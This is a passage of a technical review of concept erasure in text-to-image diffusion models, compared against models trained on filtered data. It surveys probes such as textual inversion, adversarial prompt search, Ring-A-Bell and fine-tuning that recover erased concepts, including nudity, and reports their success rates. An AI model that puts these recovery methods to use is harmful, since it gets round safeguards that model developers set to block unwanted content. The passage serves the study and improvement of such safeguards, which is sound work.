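Filtering reduced the rate by about four points with every encoder. Replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP reduced it by about seven, and an unfiltered model with SafeCLIP was safer than a filtered model with CLIP or T5-Gemma. Changing the encoder can therefore have a larger effect than filtering, which is a good reason to distrust the comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. CLIP and T5-Gemma differed by only about two points, so switching between two ordinary encoders might matter less than switching to one built for safety.

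Friedrich and colleagues then looked for a simple feature of T5-Gemma that could account for the unsafe outputs. They averaged its embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe ones, took the difference as the "unsafe direction", and removed that direction from every prompt embedding before generation. The unsafe rate was 15.6% with unchanged embeddings, 16.8% with the direction removed, and 15.4% with a random direction removed. They concluded that the denoising network, rather than one channel in the encoder, is responsible for the remaining unsafe outputs. The experiment rules out a single removable direction, but an encoder can carry the same information in many directions, and the SafeCLIP results show that the choice of encoder matters a great deal.

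### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

The main study of erased models covers 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues applied seven erasers to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the results in several ways. They began by separating two things that an eraser might do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image $x$ given a prompt $c$ satisfies

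$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model produces the image without any prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ measures how well the prompt fits the image. An eraser can stop the prompt from leading to the concept while leaving $p(x)$ alone, which Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, or it can reduce $p(x)$ for every image of the concept, which they call destruction-based removal. After avoidance, other methods can still get the model to produce the concept.

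A filtered model should look more like one produced by destruction, because training gave it no reason to assign much probability to images of the concept. The resemblance is limited because a filtered model can learn everything else normally, whereas destruction changes a finished network that uses the same weights for many concepts.

Besides textual inversion, the probes included UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for adversarial prompts. In the completion probe, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. Another probe added extra noise at each step to let generation deviate further from its usual path, and kept the best of several attempts. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the final column, which shows accuracy on unrelated concepts.

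| Eraser | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 5 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
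| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven erasers look successful on plain prompts. Textual inversion brought the concept back in 71.2% of the images from UCE and in 0.6% of those from gradient ascent. The most resistant erasers also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, and no eraser in the table scored well on both measures. Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing erasers rely on avoidance.

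No single probe would have been enough to reach that verdict. RECE held up well against UnlearnDiffAtk, but textual inversion recovered the concept in more than half of its images. STEREO resisted completion when the original model had done five steps, but when the original model had done ten, the concept returned in 21.2% of images. The task-vector model resisted textual inversion but recognisably filled in a masked part of *The Starry Night*.

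The results with extra noise also cast doubt on ordinary tests, which usually use a sampler that adds no randomness after the starting noise. When Lu and colleagues switched to a standard sampler that does, ESD-x generated the erased concept in 20.4% of images, compared with 3.6% in the plain test. Keeping the best of several attempts may account for part of the rise. Still, the change required no search for an adversarial prompt, and a user could switch samplers without meaning any harm.

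For the final version of the study, Lu and colleagues added a probe that uses a small classifier trained to recognise the concept in partly denoised latents. At each step, the classifier pushes the latent towards the concept. They report that this probe uncovered traces of the concept in models that had withstood other probes. It also needs a control most directly, because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like and could add some of that information to the latent.

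Erasers developed to resist attack can do much better than ESD. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which is about erasure that holds for any starting noise, includes results for nudity under Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against ACE, 1.4% against Receler, 45.7% against ESD and 53.1% against EAP. After training with the paper's method, the rates fell to 0.0%, 0.4%, 35.6% and 32.4%, respectively. The rates differ so much between erasers that it is unsafe to generalize about how "erased models" behave under attack.

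### What a probe can find in a model without the concept

A common weakness in tests of erased models is that the probe may supply some of the concept it appears to recover. Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods from 2023, two of which steer generation without changing the weights. Across ten object classes, textual inversion, adapted where necessary, raised average accuracy on the erased object from 9.9% to 57.9%. But some recovered concepts appeared more often than in the original model's output. After ESD had erased "church", the learned embedding produced recognisable churches 87.4% of the time, while the original model did so 79.6% of the time with the plain word. For nudity, the average count of exposed body parts was 26 after erasure and 171 with the probe, compared with 100 for the original model.

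The embedding must therefore do more than undo the erasure. It came from a search over example pictures, so it can describe a church more precisely than the word does. The finding that the erased model can draw churches still holds, because an embedding of a few hundred numbers can't store a set of photographs, and the network must be able to turn it into stone walls and a steeple. But a filtered model also learns about stone walls and towers, so a precise enough description might get it to draw something that a classifier labels a church.

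There is some evidence that erased models keep more than such parts. When Pham and colleagues gave the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased, it generated images in his style. The erased and original models evidently still interpreted the embeddings in much the same way. Trying the same transfer with an embedding learned on a filtered model would be informative.

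Probes that search for a suitable starting noise are harder still to interpret. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* that erased models can generate high-quality images of the erased concept from the right starting noise, and took this as proof that the information persists. But researchers routinely use inversion, the technique behind such searches, to reproduce and edit real photographs, so generating one particular picture this way doesn't imply that the model trained on others like it.

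Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, found an extreme case: a search without constraints could make even a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing, reconstruct the target concept. Their remedy follows from how noising works. For a latent made of $d$ numbers, the average squared size after noising should be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\alpha_t)\,d$$

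because the noise has a mean of zero and an average squared size of $d$. The false reconstructions passed through latents far smaller than this, so the new probe penalises any path that falls well below the expected value. With the constraint in place, it still recovered concepts across twelve erasers.

This strengthens the case for leftover knowledge, but a random network is a very weak control. It can't generate anything, whereas a filtered model can generate everything except the target concept, so a probe that fails on a random network might still succeed on a filtered model.

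The inpainting results are hard to interpret without a filtered model for comparison. When the researchers masked part of a picture of the target concept, a classifier recognised the concept in 77.7% of the original model's completed images and in 61.7% of those from gradient ascent, which had resisted every other probe in the table. The classifier saw the whole picture, including the real parts outside the mask, so a filtered model would probably score about as high. In that case, the test would measure almost nothing about erasure. The CLIP score that Lu and colleagues computed only for the filled-in region is more useful, at 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, but it also lacks a filtered model for comparison.

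### Why the two sets of results don't line up

Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model gave unsafe outputs for 18.3% of adversarial prompts, while Ring-A-Bell succeeded against ESD 45.7% of the time and against ACE 0.2% of the time. These figures are almost no evidence that filtering is more robust than ESD or less robust than ACE.

The adversarial tests differ in the two cases. Friedrich and colleagues used a fixed set of unsafe prompts, many from sites where people share image prompts, that were not tuned against any particular model. UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion search for an input that works on the model under test. A filtered model might do considerably worse against such a search.

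The studies also count unsafe outputs differently. Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts from their filtered model. About 16% of the images were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, so a test that keeps only the most successful of 16 attempts would make the same model look nearly three times as unsafe. The probe with extra noise keeps the most successful of several attempts, while the 18.3% comes from one image per prompt.

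Finally, the target concepts and the models differ. Friedrich and colleagues filtered nine kinds of unsafe content out of the data for a recent transformer. Lu and colleagues erased single objects and styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Because of these differences, recovering a church in 71% of images is not directly comparable to drawing something unsafe in 18%.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

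A fair test would train two models with the same architecture, frozen encoder, autoencoder, initial weights and training settings, one on all the data and the other on only the retained data. An erasure method would then edit the first model, using the filter's definition of the target concept. Each probe would be run from scratch against the original, erased and filtered models, with the same example images, amount of searching and number of attempts, and one judge would score all the results. Because filtered models vary between training runs, the test would need several of them.

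Let $a_o$, $a_e$ and $a_f$ be the rates at which a probe produces the concept from the original, erased and filtered models. The share of the original's advantage that the erased model keeps is then

$$s = \frac{a_e - a_f}{a_o - a_f}$$

The score $s$ is 1 if the erased model produces the concept as often as the original model does, and 0 if it does so only as often as the filtered model. For example, UCE's rate under textual inversion is 71.2%, and the original model's might be 80%. If the filtered model scored 5%, $s$ would be 0.88, and UCE would have erased very little. If the filtered model scored 60%, $s$ would be 0.56, and the probe could get most of the 71.2% from a model trained without the concept. Both filtered rates are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real one.

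Gradient ascent, at 0.6%, would have a negative $s$ in either case, because it would resist the probe better than a model that never trained on the concept. That is a success if the goal is to suppress the concept, but not if the goal is to remove it. The damage to unrelated concepts suggests how gradient ascent achieved this resistance.

Friedrich and colleagues have already released their trained models to researchers, so someone could erase nudity from the model trained on the natural collection and test it beside the filtered one. The natural and filtered models have the same encoder, settings and random seed. However, most erasers in the table would need adapting to the newer architecture. The gap between the two models is also small, with nudity in 4.5% of outputs against 2.7%, so $s$ would be a ratio of small and uncertain numbers.

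Objects would give a wider gap. Training one filtered model for each of the ten objects in Lu and colleagues' study would take a total of roughly 4,800 GPU-hours, about 3% of the figure for Stable Diffusion 2.0, if the models were as small as those that Creţu and colleagues trained. The experiment would work only for objects common enough in the data for the original model to learn them, which may exclude the French horn.

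## How quickly each kind of model learns the concept through fine-tuning

Unlike prompts and probes, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own images, which can bring back a concept that the developer erased. Researchers call this relearning, and they also use it as a test because it can distinguish between models that produce similar images.

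*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) justifies the test by analogy with transfer learning. A network that has trained on relevant data learns a new task faster than an untrained network, even if both do equally badly at the start. Similarly, an erased model that learns to draw churches faster than a model that never trained on them probably kept something about churches in its weights. The comparison needs a filtered model because any network that can draw houses and towers can learn to draw churches, even if it never trained on them.

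### Measuring relearning against a filtered model

Choose an accuracy $\tau$, such as a classifier recognising the concept in half of the generated images. Fine-tune the erased and filtered models on the same images of the concept, with the same settings, until each reaches $\tau$. If the erased model needs $n_e(\tau)$ images and the filtered model needs $n_f(\tau)$, the relearning ratio is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{n_e(\tau)}{n_f(\tau)}$$

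An erased model that needs 40 images to learn the concept when the filtered model needs 800 has a ratio of 0.05, so it probably kept most of what it needed to generate the concept. A ratio near 1 means that the erased model had no detectable head start over the filtered model. The ratio can also be calculated from training steps instead of images.

A ratio above 1 is harder to interpret because the erasure method may have damaged the network so badly that it learns everything slowly, as could happen with gradient ascent. Measuring how quickly the same model learns an unrelated new concept would help distinguish damage from thorough removal.

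Tran and Woo avoid choosing a threshold by adding up the error during relearning. Let $\Phi_t$ be the model's error on the target data after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, and $\Phi^*$ the error of a model fully trained on those data. Their score, the relearning convergence delay, is

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(\Phi_t - \Phi^*\right)$$

A high score means slow relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the score is provably at most $\kappa\,(\Phi_0 - \Phi^*)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. The bound holds because each step reduces the remaining error to at most $1 - 1/\kappa$ of its previous value, and the powers of $1 - 1/\kappa$ form a geometric series that sums to $\kappa$.

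Slow relearning can therefore come from a high starting error or from a loss surface on which training progresses slowly. Tests of a model's images detect only the starting error, as the toy network with two weights illustrated.

The proof doesn't cover Stable Diffusion, whose loss is not convex. When Tran and Woo added random noise to its weights during erasure with ESD, the nudity score fell from 0.413 to 0.224, but the delay score also fell, from 538 to 524. The version that generated less nudity therefore relearned it slightly faster. All eight versions of ESD and SalUn that they tested had delay scores between 507 and 538. They didn't test a model trained on filtered data, so there is no baseline for judging whether 538 is slow.

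### Erased concepts that return after training on other images

Some of the strongest evidence that an erased model has kept a concept comes from fine-tuning it on images that don't show that concept. For a particular face, we can predict how a filtered model would behave without training one. A model that never trained on pictures of the actor Andrew Garfield shouldn't start to generate images of him after training on other celebrities, so if an erased model does, its weights must still have contained his face after erasure.

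Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven erasers. One of them, SDD, fine-tunes the model to respond to the target's name as it would to an empty prompt. In one task the researchers erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned on other, randomly chosen celebrities. In another they erased automobiles, ships and birds and then fine-tuned on other objects. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.

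| Eraser | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

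Five of the seven erasers lost most of their effect on celebrities after fine-tuning. Some had been weak to begin with, since SalUn had barely erased the objects and SDD had left more than half of the celebrities recognisable. EDiff shows the loss most clearly, because its scores were almost perfect before fine-tuning. Some of the ten celebrities that MACE had erased returned after only 20 training steps on a set of 250 images.

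A third task, erasing Iron Man, gave weaker results. After fine-tuning, he appeared in 10% to 37% of images for every eraser except UCE, which stayed at zero. The margins of error were as large as 17 percentage points.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile when asked for an airplane. Tests that prompt only for the erased names miss these failures, which occurred with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE on at least one object task, but not with SalUn, Scissorhands or EDiff. UCE's near-perfect record in the table therefore leaves out some failures.

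George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, measured how much fine-tuning it takes. They fine-tuned erased models in ten stages of 50 images each, starting with the subjects closest to the target. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the same design for golf balls and Van Gogh's style. Both studies edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and both took their fine-tuning images from Stable Diffusion 3. Here are the erasers that appear in both:

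| Eraser | Target | *The Illusion of Unlearning*: recognised after erasure | Stage of revival | Aladawi and colleagues: recognised after erasure | Stage of revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Golf ball | 0% | 4 | about 5% | 1 |
| ESD-u | Van Gogh | 8% | 5 | about 5% | 6 |
| UCE | Golf ball | 1% | none | 80% | erasure failed |
| UCE | Van Gogh | 31% | erasure failed | 11% | none |
| Receler | Golf ball | 0% | none | about 5% | none |
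| Receler | Van Gogh | 0% | none | 0% | none |

In the most extreme case, an ESD-u model with golf balls erased drew them again after fine-tuning on 50 images of another subject. In the other study, the same result with the same eraser took four stages. The studies also got opposite results for UCE, which erased golf balls but not Van Gogh in one and did the reverse in the other. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings. Only Receler withstood every test, so the stage at which a concept returns in a single run is a poor basis for ranking erasers.

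The revival threshold also misses some cases in which an erased concept returns. After the eraser Selective Amnesia removed Angelina Jolie, the ten stages raised her recognition rate from 34% to 61%. *The Illusion of Unlearning* lists this as no revival because the CLIP score reached only 0.30, below the threshold of 0.32.

The fine-tuning images in these experiments were often closely related to the target concept. In the 2025 study, the first four stages for golf balls used images of golf clubs, tees, driving ranges and miniature golf. The researchers told the image generator to leave out golf balls and screened the results with a classifier, but a few missed balls would have retaught the model the erased concept.

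The stages for Van Gogh included vivid landscapes, Impressionism, Expressionism and Neo-Impressionism. A filtered model trained on those pictures might well produce images that a classifier labels as Van Gogh. The prediction that works for Andrew Garfield's face therefore fails for styles, and somebody would have to measure the filtered model instead.

The missing measurement also affects how we judge defences. Aladawi and colleagues strengthened an ESD-u model against revival, and its peak Van Gogh score during fine-tuning fell from 71.4% to 28.6%. They call this complete protection because 28.6% is under their 30% threshold. That description would be fair if a filtered model reached 28% after the same fine-tuning stages, but if the filtered model stayed at 2%, a good deal of the style would have come back in the defended model.

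Individual deleted images can also return. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 faces from a model one after another. With EDiff, more than half of the faces the model had at first forgotten had reappeared by the end.

### Why some erasures hold better than others

In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute quick relearning to where erasure leaves the model's weights. Fine-tuning erasure methods usually combine a loss that disrupts the target concept with a loss that preserves everything else. The preserving loss keeps the weights close to the original model's. The disrupting loss doesn't converge, so ordinary training can still move the weights easily, and the nearest good solution is the original model. Yuan and colleagues propose training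 the model to memorise substitute images under the target's name instead, which gives the weights a stable point to converge to.

A filtered model should be much more stable. Its training already fitted it to the retained data, so more training on similar images should change it little.

Suriyakumar and colleagues support a similar view with a simplified denoiser that guesses the noise as $Wz_t$, where $W$ is a single matrix. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the fine-tuning images. The gradient of the training loss at step $t$ is

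$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = 2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right), \qquad \Sigma_t = \alpha_t\Sigma + (1-\alpha_t)I$$

They represent the target concept as a set of directions, with $P$ the projection onto them, and define perfect erasure as $PW = 0$. They then derive a lower bound on the part of the gradient that lies in the concept's directions. Under their definition, that part also has an exact value:

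$$P\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P$$

This is never zero while any noise remains, so further training always moves the erased weights in the concept's directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the concept will inevitably resurge to some degree whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with those directions.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a change in those directions need not bring the concept back. If the fine-tuning images don't vary along them, so that $P\Sigma = 0$, the gradient is zero when $PW = P/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. With these weights, the denoiser treats everything along the concept's directions as noise and removes it, as a filtered model would have learned to do. Weights with $PW = 0$ remove nothing along those directions. In this setting, fine-tuning therefore moves the erased weights towards the filtered ones and leaves the filtered weights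 unchanged.

The calculation is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' view that erased weights are unstable, but it can't explain why a recognisable face returns. The face must come from knowledge that erasure left elsewhere in the network, and the calculation models only a single matrix.

Differences between erasure methods fit this explanation. Aladawi and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same layers that ESD-u changes, so it can easily undo the edit. In their tests, ESD-x, which edits cross-attention instead, kept Van Gogh erased, and golf balls returned at the fourth stage, compared with the first for ESD-u.

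UCE also edits only cross-attention. When Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned just those layers after UCE, they saw about the same small resurgence as when they fine-tuned the whole network. They suspect UCE resists resurgence because it maps the target's name directly to a broader concept, such as "a celebrity".

But a model that resists this kind of fine-tuning can still contain the concept, since textual inversion recovered the target from UCE's models in most images. Training on other celebrities apparently doesn't push the network to reconnect the target's name with the face, even though it still contains both.

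Some erased concepts also return faster than others. Aladawi and colleagues argue that objects are quicker to revive than styles because an object is stored in fewer weights, whereas a style depends on patterns spread across many layers. The 2025 results don't fit that rule well. With ESD, dogs came back at stage 2 and golf balls at stage 4, before Van Gogh's style at stage 5, but Pikachu came back only at stage 8.

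Visual similarity may be a better guide. Aladawi and colleagues tested a defence that continues the erasure while leaving the model's response to protected concepts unchanged. Golf balls returned at stage 4 when they protected ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs, but at stage 2 when they protected tennis balls and other sports balls. Protecting the lookalikes helped more than protecting the related objects, which suggests that erased concepts come back through shared shapes and textures.

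### How filtered models respond to fine-tuning

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small collection of attractive photographs that all four of their safety classifiers judged entirely safe, yet the models produced more unsafe outputs afterward. The fully filtered model's rate rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. The models that had trained on unsafe images rose by only 4.4 to 6.0 points. The cleanest model still produced fewer unsafe outputs than the most contaminated one, but the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

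The model with the least exposure to unsafe images gained the most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if retained knowledge caused the increase. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic, and that the classifiers flag realistic images more often. Changing the text encoder didn't prevent the increase, which was 9.4 points for the filtered model with SafeCLIP.

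The result weakens some of the evidence against erasers. In one of Suriyakumar and colleagues' tasks, fine-tuning an ESD model raised its share of unsafe images from 54.7% to 84.0%. Some of that rise might also have occurred in a filtered model. The celebrity results don't have this problem, because better photography doesn't produce a particular person's face.

Filtered models can learn a concept quickly when fine-tuned on images of the concept itself. Creţu and colleagues tested this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training, and found that fine-tuning can introduce a concept even when filtering has been perfect. In a separate test with a harmless stand-in for abusive images, they found that fine-tuning could cancel any protection filtering gave a model with public weights.

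Styles seem just as easy to teach. *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained a text-to-image model only on photographs, then trained a small add-on to its weights on a few works by one artist. In user studies and automatic tests, the adapted model imitated the artist about as well as leading models trained on huge collections that included art.

These results undermine a common way of testing erasers. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject, to fine-tune models on a few images of the concept that UCE or ESD had erased. The concepts came back with high fidelity after little training, which Liu and Zhang took as evidence that the erasers had only suppressed them. Under their formal criterion, a concept "is not genuinely removed" if small changes to the weights and the prompt can bring it back.

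By that criterion, a model that never trained on the concept could fail too. DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts, so its success in teaching churches to a model that had them erased is ambiguous until someone tries it on a model trained without churches. Liu and Zhang may well be right about UCE and ESD, since the probes in the previous section support the same conclusion, but their experiment needs the filtered model as a comparison to show it.

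Experiments on image classifiers show how misleading the relearning test can be without a baseline. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes classifiers retrained from scratch without one of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Two relearning methods raised accuracy on the missing class from 0% to an average of 85% across ten such classifiers. Models that had forgotten the class through fine-tuning regained less, averaging 5% with one method and 64% with the other. The retrained classifiers had never been trained on the missing class, so presumably the features they had learned from the other 199 were enough to recognise it.

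No published study of diffusion models seems to have compared how quickly an erased model and a filtered model learn the same concept. The experiment would take little compute for a concept newer than the model's training data. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is already a filtered model for the character Sprigatito, so a researcher could teach it the character, erase the character, and compare how many images the erased model and the original model need to learn it. The main weakness is that a concept added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to erase than one learned during the original training.

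A developer still could not tell from a relearning ratio whether a model is safe to release. Creţu and colleagues suggest a stricter goal for public weights, that adapting the model to produce an unwanted concept should take about as much effort as training from scratch. They note that current adaptation methods take less than an hour. If a filtered model can learn a style that quickly, an erased model with a ratio of 1 will too, which meets the goal of removal but not of suppression.

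Filtered language models have proved much harder to retrain than filtered image models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on a hazardous area of biology out of the pretraining data, then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left their scores on the topic unchanged but weakened two post-training safeguards. Language models may be harder to retrain because expertise in a subject consists of many separate facts that the fine-tuning text has to supply, whereas a painter's style is a fairly compact visual pattern that a few pictures can convey. If so, relearning speed should separate erased from filtered models more clearly for a broad subject than for a single style.

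## Concepts that filtered models compose from retained parts

A model that never trained on images of a concept can sometimes still generate it by combining parts that remain in the data. If a developer removes every picture of a cat in a hat but keeps other pictures of cats and of hats, the model still learns what both look like, and a user who asks for a cat in a hat may well get one. The argument for using filtered models as the standard assumes that a model lacks any concept it never saw in training images. That is false for concepts like this one, because a model can be exactly what training without those pictures produces and still have the concept.

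### Combinations, unique features and the cases in between

Concepts differ in how much of their content appears elsewhere in the training data. Everything in a picture of a cat in a hat does, but some concepts have features that appear nowhere else. Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, is close to that extreme. Creţu and colleagues prompted the model with the character's name and with 20 written descriptions, five times each, and never got a picture of Sprigatito. The model had trained on many pictures of cats, but a description presumably leaves too many details of the design unspecified.

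Most targets of erasure fall between unique concepts and combinations of retained ones. A painter shares colours, brushwork and subjects with contemporaries, so a filtered model might approximate Van Gogh's style by blending other Post-Impressionists, but its training data would lack whatever is unique to him. A character such as Spiderman is a specific arrangement of ordinary parts, and retained photographs of fans in costume can show that arrangement too. Unsafe content varies by category, and the filtered models of Friedrich and colleagues suggest that nudity is closer to a unique concept and hate closer to a combination.

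*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) points out that large models may have so many parts that many novel requests are closer to new combinations of them than to entirely new concepts. If so, filtering a collection of billions of images will leave fewer concepts truly absent than filtering one of a few thousand, and results from small filtered models may understate how much a large one can compose.

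### How diffusion models learn to combine attributes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on drawings of single objects that varied in shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training set covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The researchers specified the properties with a three-digit code instead of a caption, so that a text encoder couldn't affect the result. They then asked the models to generate the other four combinations.

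The model learned the training combinations first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw new objects that differed from a training object in one property. The small blue triangle, which differs from every training object in at least two properties, appeared rather suddenly around the 40th pass.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. An image counts as correct only if the shape, colour and size are all correct, so one weak ability holds back the whole. In their experiment the weak ability was changing the colour. They illustrate the effect with a simple model in which each of $n$ separate abilities has a probability $p$ of being learned in any time step. The probability that all of them are in place after $t$ steps is

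$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, the model has a 51% chance of having learned one particular ability after 14 steps, but only a 13% chance of having learned three. After 45 steps the figures are 90% and 73%. The calculation assumes that the abilities are independent and that the model never forgets one, neither of which real training guarantees. In a further experiment on face photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes, the order of learning held only partly.

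A filtered model's ability to compose the target concept may therefore depend on how long it trained as well as on its training data. If two developers filtered the same data in the same way but stopped training at different points, only one of their reference models might be able to draw the concept.

The variety of the retained data also matters. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on simple drawings whose properties they controlled exactly. For each pair of properties, they trained models on a quarter, half or three-quarters of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. Every value appeared in training, so only the pairings were new. The table gives the accuracy for one property in each pair on the held-out combinations.

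| Pair of properties | Property scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

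Models usually composed concepts better when they were trained on more combinations. In a separate test with a fixed number of images, spreading them over more combinations still raised accuracy, so the improvement didn't come only from larger training sets. Adding more images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. Shape and count were the exception to the benefit of more combinations, and the models mostly drew objects that touched and merged.

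These results suggest that filtering out a combination is unlikely to stop a model from generating it. Removing blue triangles from a grid of eight colours and four shapes leaves 31 of the 32 combinations, or 97%, and 75% was already enough for perfect accuracy on that pair of attributes. Similarly, filtering out cats in hats leaves cats in scarves and dogs in hats, which are close to ideal training data for generating a cat in a hat.

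Sethi and colleagues found that accuracy was much lower for values outside the training range. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels drew in-between sizes, such as 12.5 pixels, correctly 96.8% of the time. For sizes outside the range, its accuracy was 51.5%, and it failed entirely a few pixels beyond the limit. Positions well outside the trained area were correct 29.7% of the time. Training on 80,000 images instead of 10,000 made no clear difference.

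If styles behave at all like sizes, a filtered model could reproduce the style of a painter whose work lies between those of painters left in its training data, but not one whose style is more extreme than all of theirs. Nobody has shown that styles vary along a scale as sizes do, and Sethi and colleagues caution that their drawings may not be representative of natural images.

In a test on rotation, ten models were trained on arrows pointing in a limited range of directions, with only the random seed differing between them. Four could draw the arrow at every untrained angle, but three made errors of more than 30 degrees near the angle furthest from the training range. A single filtered model might therefore be a misleading reference, because it could fail to produce a concept that another model trained on the same data can produce.

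### Why some models compose and others don't

Models can differ in this ability even when they train on the same images. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained three models with the same architecture on pictures of one to three objects, then tested them on generating more. The models received different information about each picture. The model whose input marked every object's location on a grid could place up to seven objects. The model whose input marked one randomly chosen object could place two, and the model that received the locations as a list could place three.

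Bradley explains the difference with a precise account of what composing means. Suppose each condition $c_j$, such as "an object here", controls its own set of pixels $M_j$, independently of the others. The distribution of images then splits into factors:

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) = p(x_{\text{rest}}) \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{M_j} \mid c_j)$$

Here $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of the image that no condition controls. Bradley proves that a distribution has this form exactly when the ideal denoising prediction for each pixel depends only on the pixels in its own set and on the one condition that controls them. A network that has learned such predictions for one, two and three objects can handle a fourth, because the prediction for each object does not depend on the rest of the picture.

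The model that reached seven objects made local predictions of this kind, and the other two models did not. Bradley also rebuilt the model that had reached only two objects so that its architecture enforced local predictions. With the same training data and input, the rebuilt model reached nine objects. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the intervention changed only the supposed cause.

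A style affects the whole picture, so it can't have its own set of pixels. Bradley extends the theory to a network's internal features, where style and content might occupy separate parts, and reports quantitative evidence of this separation in SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models. SDXL's pixel-level predictions mostly lacked this separation between conditions. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* supports a similar view, because its method builds unseen combinations by extracting and recombining patterns from a pretrained model's predictions.

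The filtered reference model therefore depends on design choices that have no obvious connection to the filter. For example, changing how captions reach the network could let a filtered model compose a target concept that it otherwise couldn't.

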